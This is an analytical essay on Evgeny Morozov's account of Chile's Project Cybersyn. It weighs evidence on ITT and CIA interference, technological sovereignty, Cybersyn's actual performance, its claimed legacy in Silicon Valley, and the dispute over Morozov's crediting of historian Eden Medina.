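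ITT tried to stop Allende. Its board included John McCone, who had run the CIA until 1965. In 1973 McCone admitted to a Senate subcommittee that ITT had offered the CIA $1 million to keep Allende out of office, Morozov told Le Monde (Bherer, 2023, *Le Chili d'Allende nous rappelle*). The CIA turned the money down, and ITT gave money to Allende's opponents itself. After Allende won, the CIA asked how ITT could help put pressure on Chile's economy. ITT later sent Henry Kissinger's office a list of eighteen measures for destabilising the government within six months.

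Much of this rests on ITT's own correspondence, which reached the press in 1972. The investigator Jack Blum recalled in Tax Justice Network's *Jack Blum ITT and Chile* (2024) that documents about the election turned up after American authorities had begun investigating the company over other matters. ITT people said privately that the memos only reported events. That is hard to accept for the $1 million, given McCone's testimony, but the list of eighteen measures proves only that someone proposed them.

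Morozov is less careful about Allende's response, writing that he nationalised the telephone company. But according to The Wall Street Journal's *Chile Formally Takes ITT Stake In Phone Firm* (1974), the government "intervened" in the company in 1971 and took over its operations, while ITT kept its 70 per cent stake. Allende had promised to expropriate that stake, but it was the military regime that did so, in December 1974, as a formality that would allow it to compensate ITT. ITT eventually collected $150 million from Pinochet and the US government.

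### Cybersyn's place in a wider policy

As Morozov described the policy to Lima, Chile took over the telephones as a defensive measure and also tried to build its own technological capacity. It had set up a technological research institute, Intec, a year or so before Allende took office, to give state companies and ministries expertise they would otherwise buy abroad. Morozov calls it the "anti-McKinsey" of its day. CORFO, Intec's parent, also started a National Electronics Company, which was supposed to build a semiconductor plant in the north.

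Chile expected to do this with other countries. In 1969 it had signed the Andean Pact with Bolivia, Colombia, Ecuador and Peru, partly to bargain together over foreign technology and do joint research. On 1 August 1973, six weeks before the coup, Allende's foreign minister, Orlando Letelier, complained at a meeting in Lima that about 500 multinationals controlled 90 per cent of the world's productive technology. He proposed an international fund that would give poorer countries access to patents and research, much as the International Monetary Fund gives them access to money.

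Morozov sees Cybersyn as the software for the nationalisation programme. He points out that it grew out of CORFO and was based at Intec, that many of the young engineers knew dependency theory well, and that Bonsiepe, who designed the operations room, cited Frank in his essays. These links are real but fairly loose. The people who built Cybersyn read the same books and worked in the same buildings as the people who wanted technological independence, but that doesn't show that dependency theory shaped the system. Beer's design came out of the British steel industry, and Flores wrote to him because CORFO was short of managers. The US ambassador had made the shortage worse by encouraging professionals to leave.

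Morozov himself concedes much of this. In "Liberty Machines and Dark Tech", his interview with Nick Serpe for Dissent magazine, he describes a chaotic process with no strategic plan. Cybersyn was a response to an emergency, though it suited Allende's technology policy. Belshaw quotes the interview at length in *Dark Tech and Project Cybersyn*.

### Dark tech

The media sheet for *The Santiago Boys* defines "dark tech" as "the tools of surveillance, propaganda, and control", and argues that Allende's enemies used these tools to overthrow him. In *Salvador Allende quiso crear una internet socialista*, an interview with the Argentine news site Cenital, Morozov called the term a metaphor. He said that the companies and agencies that can help a country plan and build its infrastructure can also help prepare a coup.

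The telephone is one example, since a ministry needs it to do its work and whoever runs the exchange can listen. Morozov told Veiga that the CIA used electronic devices to eavesdrop on Allende and his government. Allende once asked ITT to check his residence and the presidential palace for bugs. The argument also covers propaganda, and the main example is El Mercurio, the leading opposition newspaper, whose funding ITT discussed with the CIA. Pinochet's secret police later used telex too, in a network of computers and teleprinters that Morozov compares to Cybersyn.

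Morozov told Serpe that Cybersyn's engineers had unrealistically assumed Allende would be allowed to govern. They had prepared for shortages and breakdowns, but Allende also depended on an unstable coalition of six parties and faced opponents who were preparing to remove his government. ITT, the CIA, Chilean industrialists and Brazil's government had all tried to keep him from taking office.

Dark tech is too broad a concept to explain why Cybersyn ended, though. It covers phone taps, newspaper subsidies and secret-police telexes, which worked in different ways and probably did not matter equally. It also leaves out political trouble that Morozov describes elsewhere. He told Cenital that Flores's promotion to higher office deprived the project of its only protector, that CORFO then did everything it could to block Cybersyn, and that the project was in serious difficulty before the coup. In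 *Bernardo Andrews*, an interview on The Santiago Boys website, Flores's friend Andrews remembers that political pressures had forced Flores to distance himself from the project by early 1973. It is odd that CORFO obstructs Cybersyn in the Cenital interview, since the New Statesman essay presents the agency as the instrument of technological independence.

### Sovereignty on imported machines

Much of Cybersyn came from abroad, including the mainframe and the forecasting method. Beer was the kind of foreign consultant that Intec was supposed to make unnecessary.

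Morozov sees this as evidence of the problem the Santiago Boys were trying to solve. He told Bherer that Washington's "invisible blockade" stopped deliveries of new technology and of parts to maintain what Chile already had. A country that makes its own computers, or can buy them from several friendly suppliers, is harder to pressure in this way. Morozov also told Cenital that Chile brought in two computers for the project. Medina's account, in which the team had to share one computer the state already owned, illustrates the shortage better.

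But pursuing sovereignty made the shortage worse, at least in the short run, and Allende had only three years. His government was taking over one American technology company while depending on another, IBM, which retreated from Chile for fear of being nationalised too.

Morozov's first answer is to praise what Chile's engineers achieved. In a speech in Santiago two days before the anniversary of the coup, which Progressive International published as *Cybersyn has much to teach us today* (2023), he said that building anything so sophisticated under an embargo showed how much the coup had destroyed. He told Veiga that American analysts who read about the project in 1973 thought the reports were false because they believed Chile could not have done it. This credits the engineers' skill but doesn't show that Chile could have made the machines they used.

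His better answer is that small countries should not try alone, which is why Letelier's fund and the Andean Pact matter so much to him. Five countries could share research and refuse bad terms together. He thinks that with the semiconductor plant and the rest of the programme, Chile might have become a democratic South Korea or Taiwan. This comparison conflicts with his own theory, because South Korea and Taiwan built their electronics industries as American allies with American customers. If power determines which countries get to innovate, Chile's chances of doing the same against American opposition were much worse.

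In a sympathetic Peoples Dispatch article about Morozov's work, Prabir Purkayastha uses the semiconductor plant to argue that patent reform can help a country acquire knowledge, but the country then has to combine many kinds of knowledge in factories that can produce complicated things. Letelier's fund would have dealt with the first task and left most of the second undone.

The historian Patricio Silva, who studies Chilean technocracy at Leiden University, is more sceptical. In *Patricio Silva*, one of the Santiago Boys transcripts that Morozov published, he says that Flores was ahead of his time and that Chile was not ready for such technology because it lacked trained people and the money for more computers. He also describes how CORFO lost expertise under Allende, when it often appointed people for their party connections and many of its experienced staff left.

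Silva's history points to a broader risk in protecting national industry. When President Jorge Alessandri tried to open the economy after 1958, many Chilean manufacturers gave him little support. After two decades of subsidies and protection, which began in CORFO's early days, they depended on the state instead of on foreigners and did not want to compete with Europe, Japan and the United States. Morozov would probably reply that Allende meant to run industry for national development, not to shelter its owners. Still, the managers of a state-owned semiconductor plant with no competitors would also have been tempted to rely on state protection.

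Technological sovereignty means being able to choose, build and control the technology a country depends on. Chile made unusually good choices about how to use its computers, and had some control over them until spare parts or political protection ran out, but it could build very little. Cybersyn is therefore good evidence that a small country can use imported technology for its own purposes, but almost no evidence about whether it can do without the imports.

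### What Morozov wants now

Morozov does not think sovereignty over technology is worth much by itself. He asked Lima what a country would gain by escaping Google while it still depended on J.P. Morgan, Goldman Sachs and the IMF. He told Bherer that start-up incubators won't bring independence either, because independence requires mastering large-scale technologies such as AI. He complained to Cenital that countries pay for AI twice, first when public money funds the research papers that companies use to train their models, and again when the public buys the resulting services. He compared this to exporting lithium and importing batteries, and called for Latin American governments to finance AI development together.

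He summed up his alternative in the title of a Jacobin interview, *We Need a Nonmarket Modernist Project*. He wants the left to use advanced technology without relying on markets to direct it, and to take an interest in management, which socialists have often left to business schools. Cybersyn appeals to him because, as he told Veiga, it was a way of managing companies, not a plan for the whole economy. He thinks people who see only a choice between the market and Soviet planning overlook that possibility.

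Morozov's recent writing makes Cybersyn harder to hold up as a model. In The Ideas Letter's *Socialism After AI*, which Nueva Sociedad published in Spanish as *El socialismo después de la IA* (2026), he objects to socialists treating technology as a neutral tool that a better government could use for better goals. He criticises the economist Aaron Benanav, who proposes that elected investment boards weigh aims such as ecology, free time and the quality of work, using a public "Data Matrix" that shows the trade-offs. Morozov argues that people's values change as they use a technology, so no board can settle the criteria beforehand. Talking to chatbots, for example, became part of daily life without a vote, and it is already changing what people think about teaching and authorship.

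Benanav answered in *A Real Political Economy of Technology* (The Ideas Letter) that his boards would not fix values in advance, because criteria would gain practical meaning through funding decisions. In *The Socialist Charcuterie Board* (The Ideas Letter), Morozov asked by what mechanism this would happen. The question is fair, but it also applies to his own proposal. He would like cities, cooperatives and movements to run many AI projects of their own, such as a city model trained on local documents under rules that residents set, and to keep or abandon the projects as they learn. Someone would still have to decide which projects get the computers. Cybersyn, with its agreed indices and its room for viewing them, looks much more like Benanav's Data Matrix than like Morozov's proposal.

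In October 2026 Morozov took the criticism further in *Un proyecto militante debe formular alternativas más allá del boicot*, an interview with the Uruguayan weekly Brecha. He said that even efficiency depends on culture and often reflects who has power, so what is efficient on Wall Street need not be efficient for a Latin American farmer. Beer's ratios partly meet this point, since they measured each factory against its own capability. But they were based on the assumption that more output was better, which made sense in a country running short of goods.

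Morozov's main worry in that interview was that the left would reject AI altogether. He said that activists in the United States equate AI with data centres and data centres with capitalism, and then refuse to hear what the technology could do for society. He thinks AI could help socialists coordinate a society without relying on the market, a problem they have never solved. He also thinks AI's present form could change, since the giant data centres exist because companies sell general models that must produce text, images and video for any subscriber at any hour.

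That might make independence cheaper if smaller models were good enough for what a city or a clinic needs. He has cited The Syllabus, his own service for selecting worthwhile reading and video, as proof that public institutions could build alternatives with a few developers and a small budget. But The Syllabus is a far smaller project than the large-scale AI that he told Bherer a country must master.

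Morozov expects states to decide the outcome. According to Brecha, which describes him as living in China, he sees Chinese national development as an alternative to the American corporate model and thinks other countries will have to align with one of the two powers or find a third way. The Andean Pact was an attempt at a third way, but Chile left it in October 1976, a month after Pinochet's agents killed Letelier with a car bomb in Washington.

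## What the historical record supports, and who established it

Morozov uses Cybersyn as evidence for both of his arguments, although the project lasted only twenty-two months. Most of what outsiders know about its performance comes from Medina's *Cybernetic Revolutionaries*, so people who disagree about whether it worked usually disagree about how to interpret her findings.

### Did Cybersyn work?

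During the national strike of October 1972, the government used the telex network to direct the trucks it still controlled. Truck owners, most of them conservatives with small businesses, had started the strike. Gustavo Silva, then CORFO's executive secretary for energy, said the machines helped bring supplies into the city with only about 200 trucks, according to a passage that a reader quotes beneath Munger's *The Tragedy of Stafford Beer* (2023). Medina compares the network with ARPANET, the American military forerunner of the internet, which already had fifteen nodes and e-mail in 1971. Chile's network was much cruder, but it was cheap and let officials exchange messages quickly along the whole length of the country.

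Allende ended the strike with a political compromise, bringing senior generals into his cabinet and appeasing conservatives for a while without abandoning his programme. The network did not break the strike, though some retellings imply that it did. Shalizi, who draws on Medina's book, thinks the network bought the government time and a better bargaining position.

It is harder to say whether this was a success for cybernetics. Shalizi says the government made no use of Cyberstride, the operations room or any cybernetic principle. Telex's main advantage over the telephone was that it left a written record, and he thinks telegrams would have done as well. The blogger Alex Harrowell read the same book and concluded that the emergency brought the system fairly close to Beer's design, though in a centralised form. The telexes could settle this by showing whether staff solved most problems locally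 and passed up only the rest, as Beer recommended, or sent everything to Santiago for a decision, which would mean the government simply had a good telegraph service.

Cyberstride eventually ran, but its warnings came too late. Raúl Espejo, who directed the project's operations, recalls in *Cybersyn, big data, variety engineering and governance* (2022) that data and reports took a few days to arrive, which the team called "almost real time". At the imaginary cotton mill, Wednesday's figure was the first to show that Tuesday's fall was lasting. With a four-day delay, the warning would reach the mill on Sunday, after the loom had been broken for most of a week.

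Harrowell explains that the delay also reinforced itself, because the many firms that sent their figures late received predictions of things that had already happened and saw no reason to catch up. Medina describes attempts to connect the telex machines directly to the mainframe, but Shalizi could not tell whether they succeeded. Dated copies of the factories' messages and the replies would show whether the delay was shrinking by September 1973. If it was, the coup may have interrupted a system that was about to become useful.

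Beer's safeguard for the factories was to give them time to fix a fault before anyone above them heard about it. In practice, according to the passage Shalizi quotes from Medina, staff alerted the factory, CORFO's telex room and Espejo at the same time. Medina suggested that bypassing the safeguard may have taken only a short walk from the telex room to another office. A factory's autonomy therefore depended on officials choosing not to act on what they knew, though this doesn't prove that CORFO abused the information.

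Shalizi also concludes that ordinary workers took no real part. In his account, engineers worked out what to measure and managers sent the figures, but Espejo remembers engineers agreeing the indicators with both managers and workers. Notes from a few of those factory visits, showing who attended and whose suggestions the engineers accepted, would be better evidence than either man's general statement. Harrowell reports that Medina's central criticism is that the software was designed on the assumption that a worker was a man in a factory. That left out peasants and even miners, although Chile's economy depended on copper.

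The other two components did less. CHECO produced some models, but Shalizi found no mention in Medina's book of a decision-maker consulting them. Some of Chile's best graphic designers had to draw every chart for the operations room by hand. In September 1973 Allende asked to have the room moved to the presidential palace, but Shalizi and Harrowell both suspect he really wanted the telex network close by.

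Peter Dorman, commenting on Munger's essay, raised the more basic objection that Cybersyn had no System Two, the part of Beer's model through which units sort out conflicts among themselves. Factories sent detailed information to the centre and got information back, which to him looked like "souped up central planning". Beer's daughter Vanilla replied that a paper her father wrote in Santiago in November 1971 explains how System Two would work. Her reply addresses what the team planned to build, but Dorman was mainly objecting to what it had built.

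Medina knows these failings well but still thinks more highly of the project than Shalizi does. In her 2015 paper she says that the design reinforced gender bias and had little to do with many of Chile's political problems. But she is judging a system its builders never finished, and she gives them credit for what they tried to do with one mediocre computer. She also thinks their critics exaggerated. In 1973 a New Scientist editorial warned that Beer, if he succeeded, would have created "one of the most powerful weapons in history". The late figures and hand-drawn charts support her view that such fears were exaggerated.

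Espejo defends Cybersyn by arguing that its huge contribution was the Viable System Model, not its technology. He accepts some criticism of the implementation as fair. The operations room, for example, displayed plenty of information but gave the people in it few ways to communicate decisions to anyone outside. Espejo has a stake in the model because he later founded a consultancy, chaired by Beer, that helped companies apply it. But his later career also provides the closest thing to a test of the software.

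In Britain, Espejo and his students developed Cyberstride into Cyberfilter, a program for microcomputers, and his company worked on installing it at firms including 3M and Hydro Aluminium. The clients wanted help with their organisation more than they wanted the program. In Uruguay, a team under Víctor Ganón used Cyberfilter and the same forecasting method to track figures for the office of President Julio María Sanguinetti. Espejo thinks this project, URUCIB, influenced national decisions, but he was disappointed that it gave the president better information without changing the balance of power between the government and the companies.

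That is close to what Shalizi thinks Cybersyn would have become if Allende had survived: a pioneering "dashboard", which tracks performance and raises an alarm when something changes. Dashboards are useful if people measure the right things and can act on them, but they also give people a reason to fudge the figures. A mill that weaves 8,000 metres a day and could weave 10,000 has a productivity of 0.80. If it reports a capacity of only 9,000, its productivity rises to 0.89 even though it weaves no more cloth. Shalizi noticed that Medina does not discuss this problem, which would have mattered more as the system became more important.

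Morozov's lessons depend on this record to very different degrees. His 2014 comparison depends mostly on Cybersyn's design, because a plan can anticipate Amazon even if it is never carried out. His argument for technological sovereignty depends on the record even less. Morozov called Cybersyn "an entry point into a much bigger story" in his Santiago speech, and Chile's plans for semiconductors and regional research would be just as interesting if Cyberstride had never produced a warning.

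Cybersyn offers almost no evidence for Morozov's suggestion that digital feedback could coordinate production without markets. When Cyberstride found a shortage, managers and officials still had to rush to find another supplier. Morozov also praises Cybersyn for leaving the final decision to people. It did, but they were mostly managers and officials, so he needs a better example if he means the workers.

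### Did Silicon Valley learn from it?

The last episode of *The Santiago Boys* is titled "Cybersyn in Silicon Valley", and the series promises its heroes an unexpected afterlife there. Many things in California resemble Cybersyn, but a historian would have to find a person, document or program that carried something from Cybersyn to them to show that they descend from it.

Flores is the obvious candidate for a link between Cybersyn and the technology industry. After his release from Pinochet's prison camps, he went to California, where he became an entrepreneur and worked with Terry Winograd, the computer scientist who later supervised Google co-founder Larry Page. The media sheet for *The Santiago Boys* credits their collaboration with a profound impact on the technology industry. The two did write an influential book, *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), which treats organisations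 as networks of conversations in which people make requests and promises. Some of the book's ideas could go back to Santiago, since Espejo says that talking to Beer in 1971 taught him to distinguish information from communication.

The link from there to Google is much weaker. Page's search engine ranked websites by the links between them, a method that doesn't obviously derive from Beer's work. Page studied under Winograd, whose co-author had worked on the Chilean project, but this doesn't show that the project influenced Page. A letter or draft in which Winograd or Page drew on the project would strengthen the case.

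According to Grandin, the New Yorker essay says that Bonsiepe's work inspired Steve Jobs. If so, Apple may owe something to the designer of the operations room, but the debt would be for clean shapes and simple controls, not for a method of managing an economy. Resemblance alone is also weak evidence of influence. People often compare the room to the bridge of the starship in *Star Trek*, yet its designers insisted to Medina that they had not copied science fiction. Shalizi guesses that the Chileans and Hollywood drew on the same sources.

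Companies also had their own sources. Shalizi recommends a history of the chart room at DuPont, the American chemical company, whose executives were looking at performance charts together long before Beer went to Chile. Much of the software that firms use to track parts and stock grew out of ordinary office work. IBM sold programs that listed the components of each product, and former IBM programmers in West Germany used what they had learned at the company to start SAP. East German programmers reworked the same IBM ideas into a production system for socialist industry. That system ran for years and is probably the best place to start looking for a socialist forerunner of modern logistics.

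Cybersyn has a respectable documented legacy, but it leads to executive information systems rather than to Google. Cyberfilter went to European companies and the Uruguayan presidency. Robert Bittlestone's British company Metapraxis, whose board Beer advised, specialised in building management decision rooms around the world.

Grandin thought Morozov had missed a darker history. "The Planning Machine" says that Pinochet dismantled Cybersyn because he had no need for real-time planning. Grandin replied that Pinochet did need computers, for his secret police's work in Operation Condor, in which South America's military dictatorships shared intelligence on their opponents and hunted them across borders. In *Uncovering Operation Condor*, a podcast episode by the human-rights organisation WOLA, Peter Kornbluh, who has spent decades uncovering the files, describes declassified documents that set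 out monthly dues and membership fees alongside procedures for locating and killing people.

Condor's founding documents called for a central data bank in Santiago on people and organisations connected with "subversion". Grandin quotes John Dinges's *The Condor Years*, in which an FBI agent, Scherrer, says he learned that the CIA had given the Chilean secret police computers and training. He presumed that Condor's data bank used them. Patrice McSherry's *Predatory States* says more firmly that the CIA supplied computers to both national agencies and Condor. In Uruguay, officials used computers to classify every citizen by "degree of dangerousness".

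Grandin's comparison is closer than Morozov's, because Condor kept files on named people, as today's data companies do, whereas Cybersyn collected a few numbers about each factory. But Grandin doesn't show that today's practices descend from Condor either. If the CIA supplied the machines, the technology travelled from the United States to Chile, and Condor grew out of American surveillance rather than giving rise to it. New York's police were already checking drivers against a computer file in 1965. Grandin's case would need evidence that methods also travelled from Condor to the United States, for example through a contractor who took them back to commercial work. Procurement records could at least show what the data bank ran on, which Scherrer only presumed.

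Morozov's podcast covers the part of the story that Grandin said Morozov had missed. The eighth episode, "Of condors and caravans", follows Pinochet's spymaster and his computers and telexes. According to the media sheet, the podcast will explore the "uncanny similarity" between the set-ups of Cybersyn and Condor. This answers the charge of omission, but the similarity doesn't establish whether Condor's network derived from Cybersyn's, because two networks of telexes and computers in the same city in the same decade would look alike whoever had built them.

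There were similar efforts elsewhere in Latin America. In the 1960s Manuel Sadosky's Instituto de Cálculo in Buenos Aires was using computers for public planning, and Oscar Varsavsky was using numerical models to test alternative "styles of development". In the 1970s the Fundación Bariloche in Argentina built a world model in response to *The Limits to Growth*, which predicted physical limits to economic expansion. The foundation designed its model around meeting everyone's basic needs and argued that the real limits were political. Beer later worked in Mexico, Venezuela, Colombia and Uruguay.

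The number of such projects across Latin America supports *The Santiago Boys* (2023) more than "The Planning Machine" (2014). It fits Morozov's later claim that Latin Americans had serious technological ambitions of their own, which dictatorships and later free-market reforms cut short. It also makes it harder to single out one room in Santiago as the place where government by data began.

### The dispute over credit

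Morozov named Medina only once in "The Planning Machine", his review of her book. The mention came in the tenth paragraph, where he referred to "her entertaining history of Project Cybersyn". The book had won prizes from the Society for the History of Technology and the Computer History Museum. Historians of computing soon complained on Twitter and on the mailing list of SIGCIS, their professional group, that readers would mistake her research for his.

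Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, distinguished two definitions of plagiarism. The narrow one is copying someone's words, and he had seen nobody accuse Morozov of that. The broader one includes using someone's research and argument without proper acknowledgement. Vinsel did not call the essay plagiarism, but he thought it failed to acknowledge its reliance on Medina's work, and he wanted Morozov to apologize publicly and the magazine to publish a correction.

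Morozov answered that he had written a book review and had mentioned the book. He said New Yorker reviewers name an author more than once mainly when arguing with that author. That is a poor description of the magazine. A second post, Vinsel's *@EvgenyMorozov @NewYorker #ShowUsTheMissingPages*, cites counts of 38 mentions in a review by George Packer and 20 in one by Louis Menand.

Morozov's other defence was stronger. He had done his own research, including work on Beer's papers, and said that quite a few passages that seemed to summarise Medina did not draw on her book. Vinsel accepted this. But it meant that almost no one except Morozov could tell which findings were his, which is why readers need acknowledgements. The historian Thomas Haigh estimated that about twenty paragraphs closely followed Medina's argument and evidence. Someone could test this estimate by comparing those paragraphs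 with Morozov's notes and the archive.

Janet Browne, who chaired the Harvard department where Morozov was a doctoral student, praised Medina's book and defended Morozov. She said that nobody had found evidence of plagiarism and that it was normal for "highbrow journalism" to have few citations. She also confirmed that several pages of the essay, including comments on the book, "were cut for space reasons". If so, Morozov had originally given Medina more attention, and some of the blame belongs to his editors. Vinsel asked Morozov and the magazine to publish the earlier version, which would show how much attention she had received. Vinsel did not think lack of space excused the result, and it is hard to disagree, since crediting Medina takes only a few words.

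Haigh extended Browne's argument on the SIGCIS list. He suggested that if nothing had gone wrong and this was simply how the New Yorker treats an award-winning scholar, perhaps the magazine and scholarship should be kept apart.

Byfield (2014) thought the historians were overreacting. In *Evgeny Morozov and the Perils of "Highbrow Journalism"*, posted to the nettime mailing list, he agreed that Morozov should have credited Medina more clearly and that his editors should have ensured it. But he pointed out that heavy citation is a recent habit, and that many influential works of non-fiction from before the mid-1980s have references much more like Morozov's. He attributed the anger partly to the insecurity of academic careers, which depend on citations. That may explain the historians' anger, but one mention of Medina is still not enough in a review of her book.

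When the subject came up again on nettime in June 2026, he was much harsher about Morozov. He described most of the essay as a stylish retelling of Medina's work. He said the podcast had been a chance to put things right but that, unless he had missed something, its ten hours never mentioned her.

The charge that Morozov left Medina out of *The Santiago Boys* is harder to establish than the one about the essay. The credits on the podcast's website list Flores, Bonsiepe, Espejo and Vanilla Beer, among many others, but not Medina. However, credits don't necessarily list every source, and the site also publishes interviews and reading lists. Confirming the omission would require searching those and all nine episodes. The podcast's interviews also give it a much better claim to be original research than the essay had.

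It is less certain how well *The Santiago Boys* handles Cybersyn itself. Although Vanilla Beer appears in the podcast's credits, she called its account of the project "astonishingly trivial and often inaccurate" in her reply to Munger. She listed no errors about the system, however. Shalizi finished Medina's book in October 2023, three months after the podcast came out, and remarked that the book seemed to have no successors.

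Enrique Rivera and Catalina Ossa were also researching Cybersyn's history in Chile by 2007, four years before Medina's book appeared. They interviewed surviving participants and reconstructed one of the operations room's chairs. Andrew Pickering devoted a large part of *The Cybernetic Brain* (2010) to Beer and Cybersyn. Historians suggested that Morozov had also drawn on that book for Beer's correspondence with the musician Brian Eno. Morozov replied that he had read it when it came out and found it awful. Vinsel pointed out that disliking a book is no reason not to cite it.
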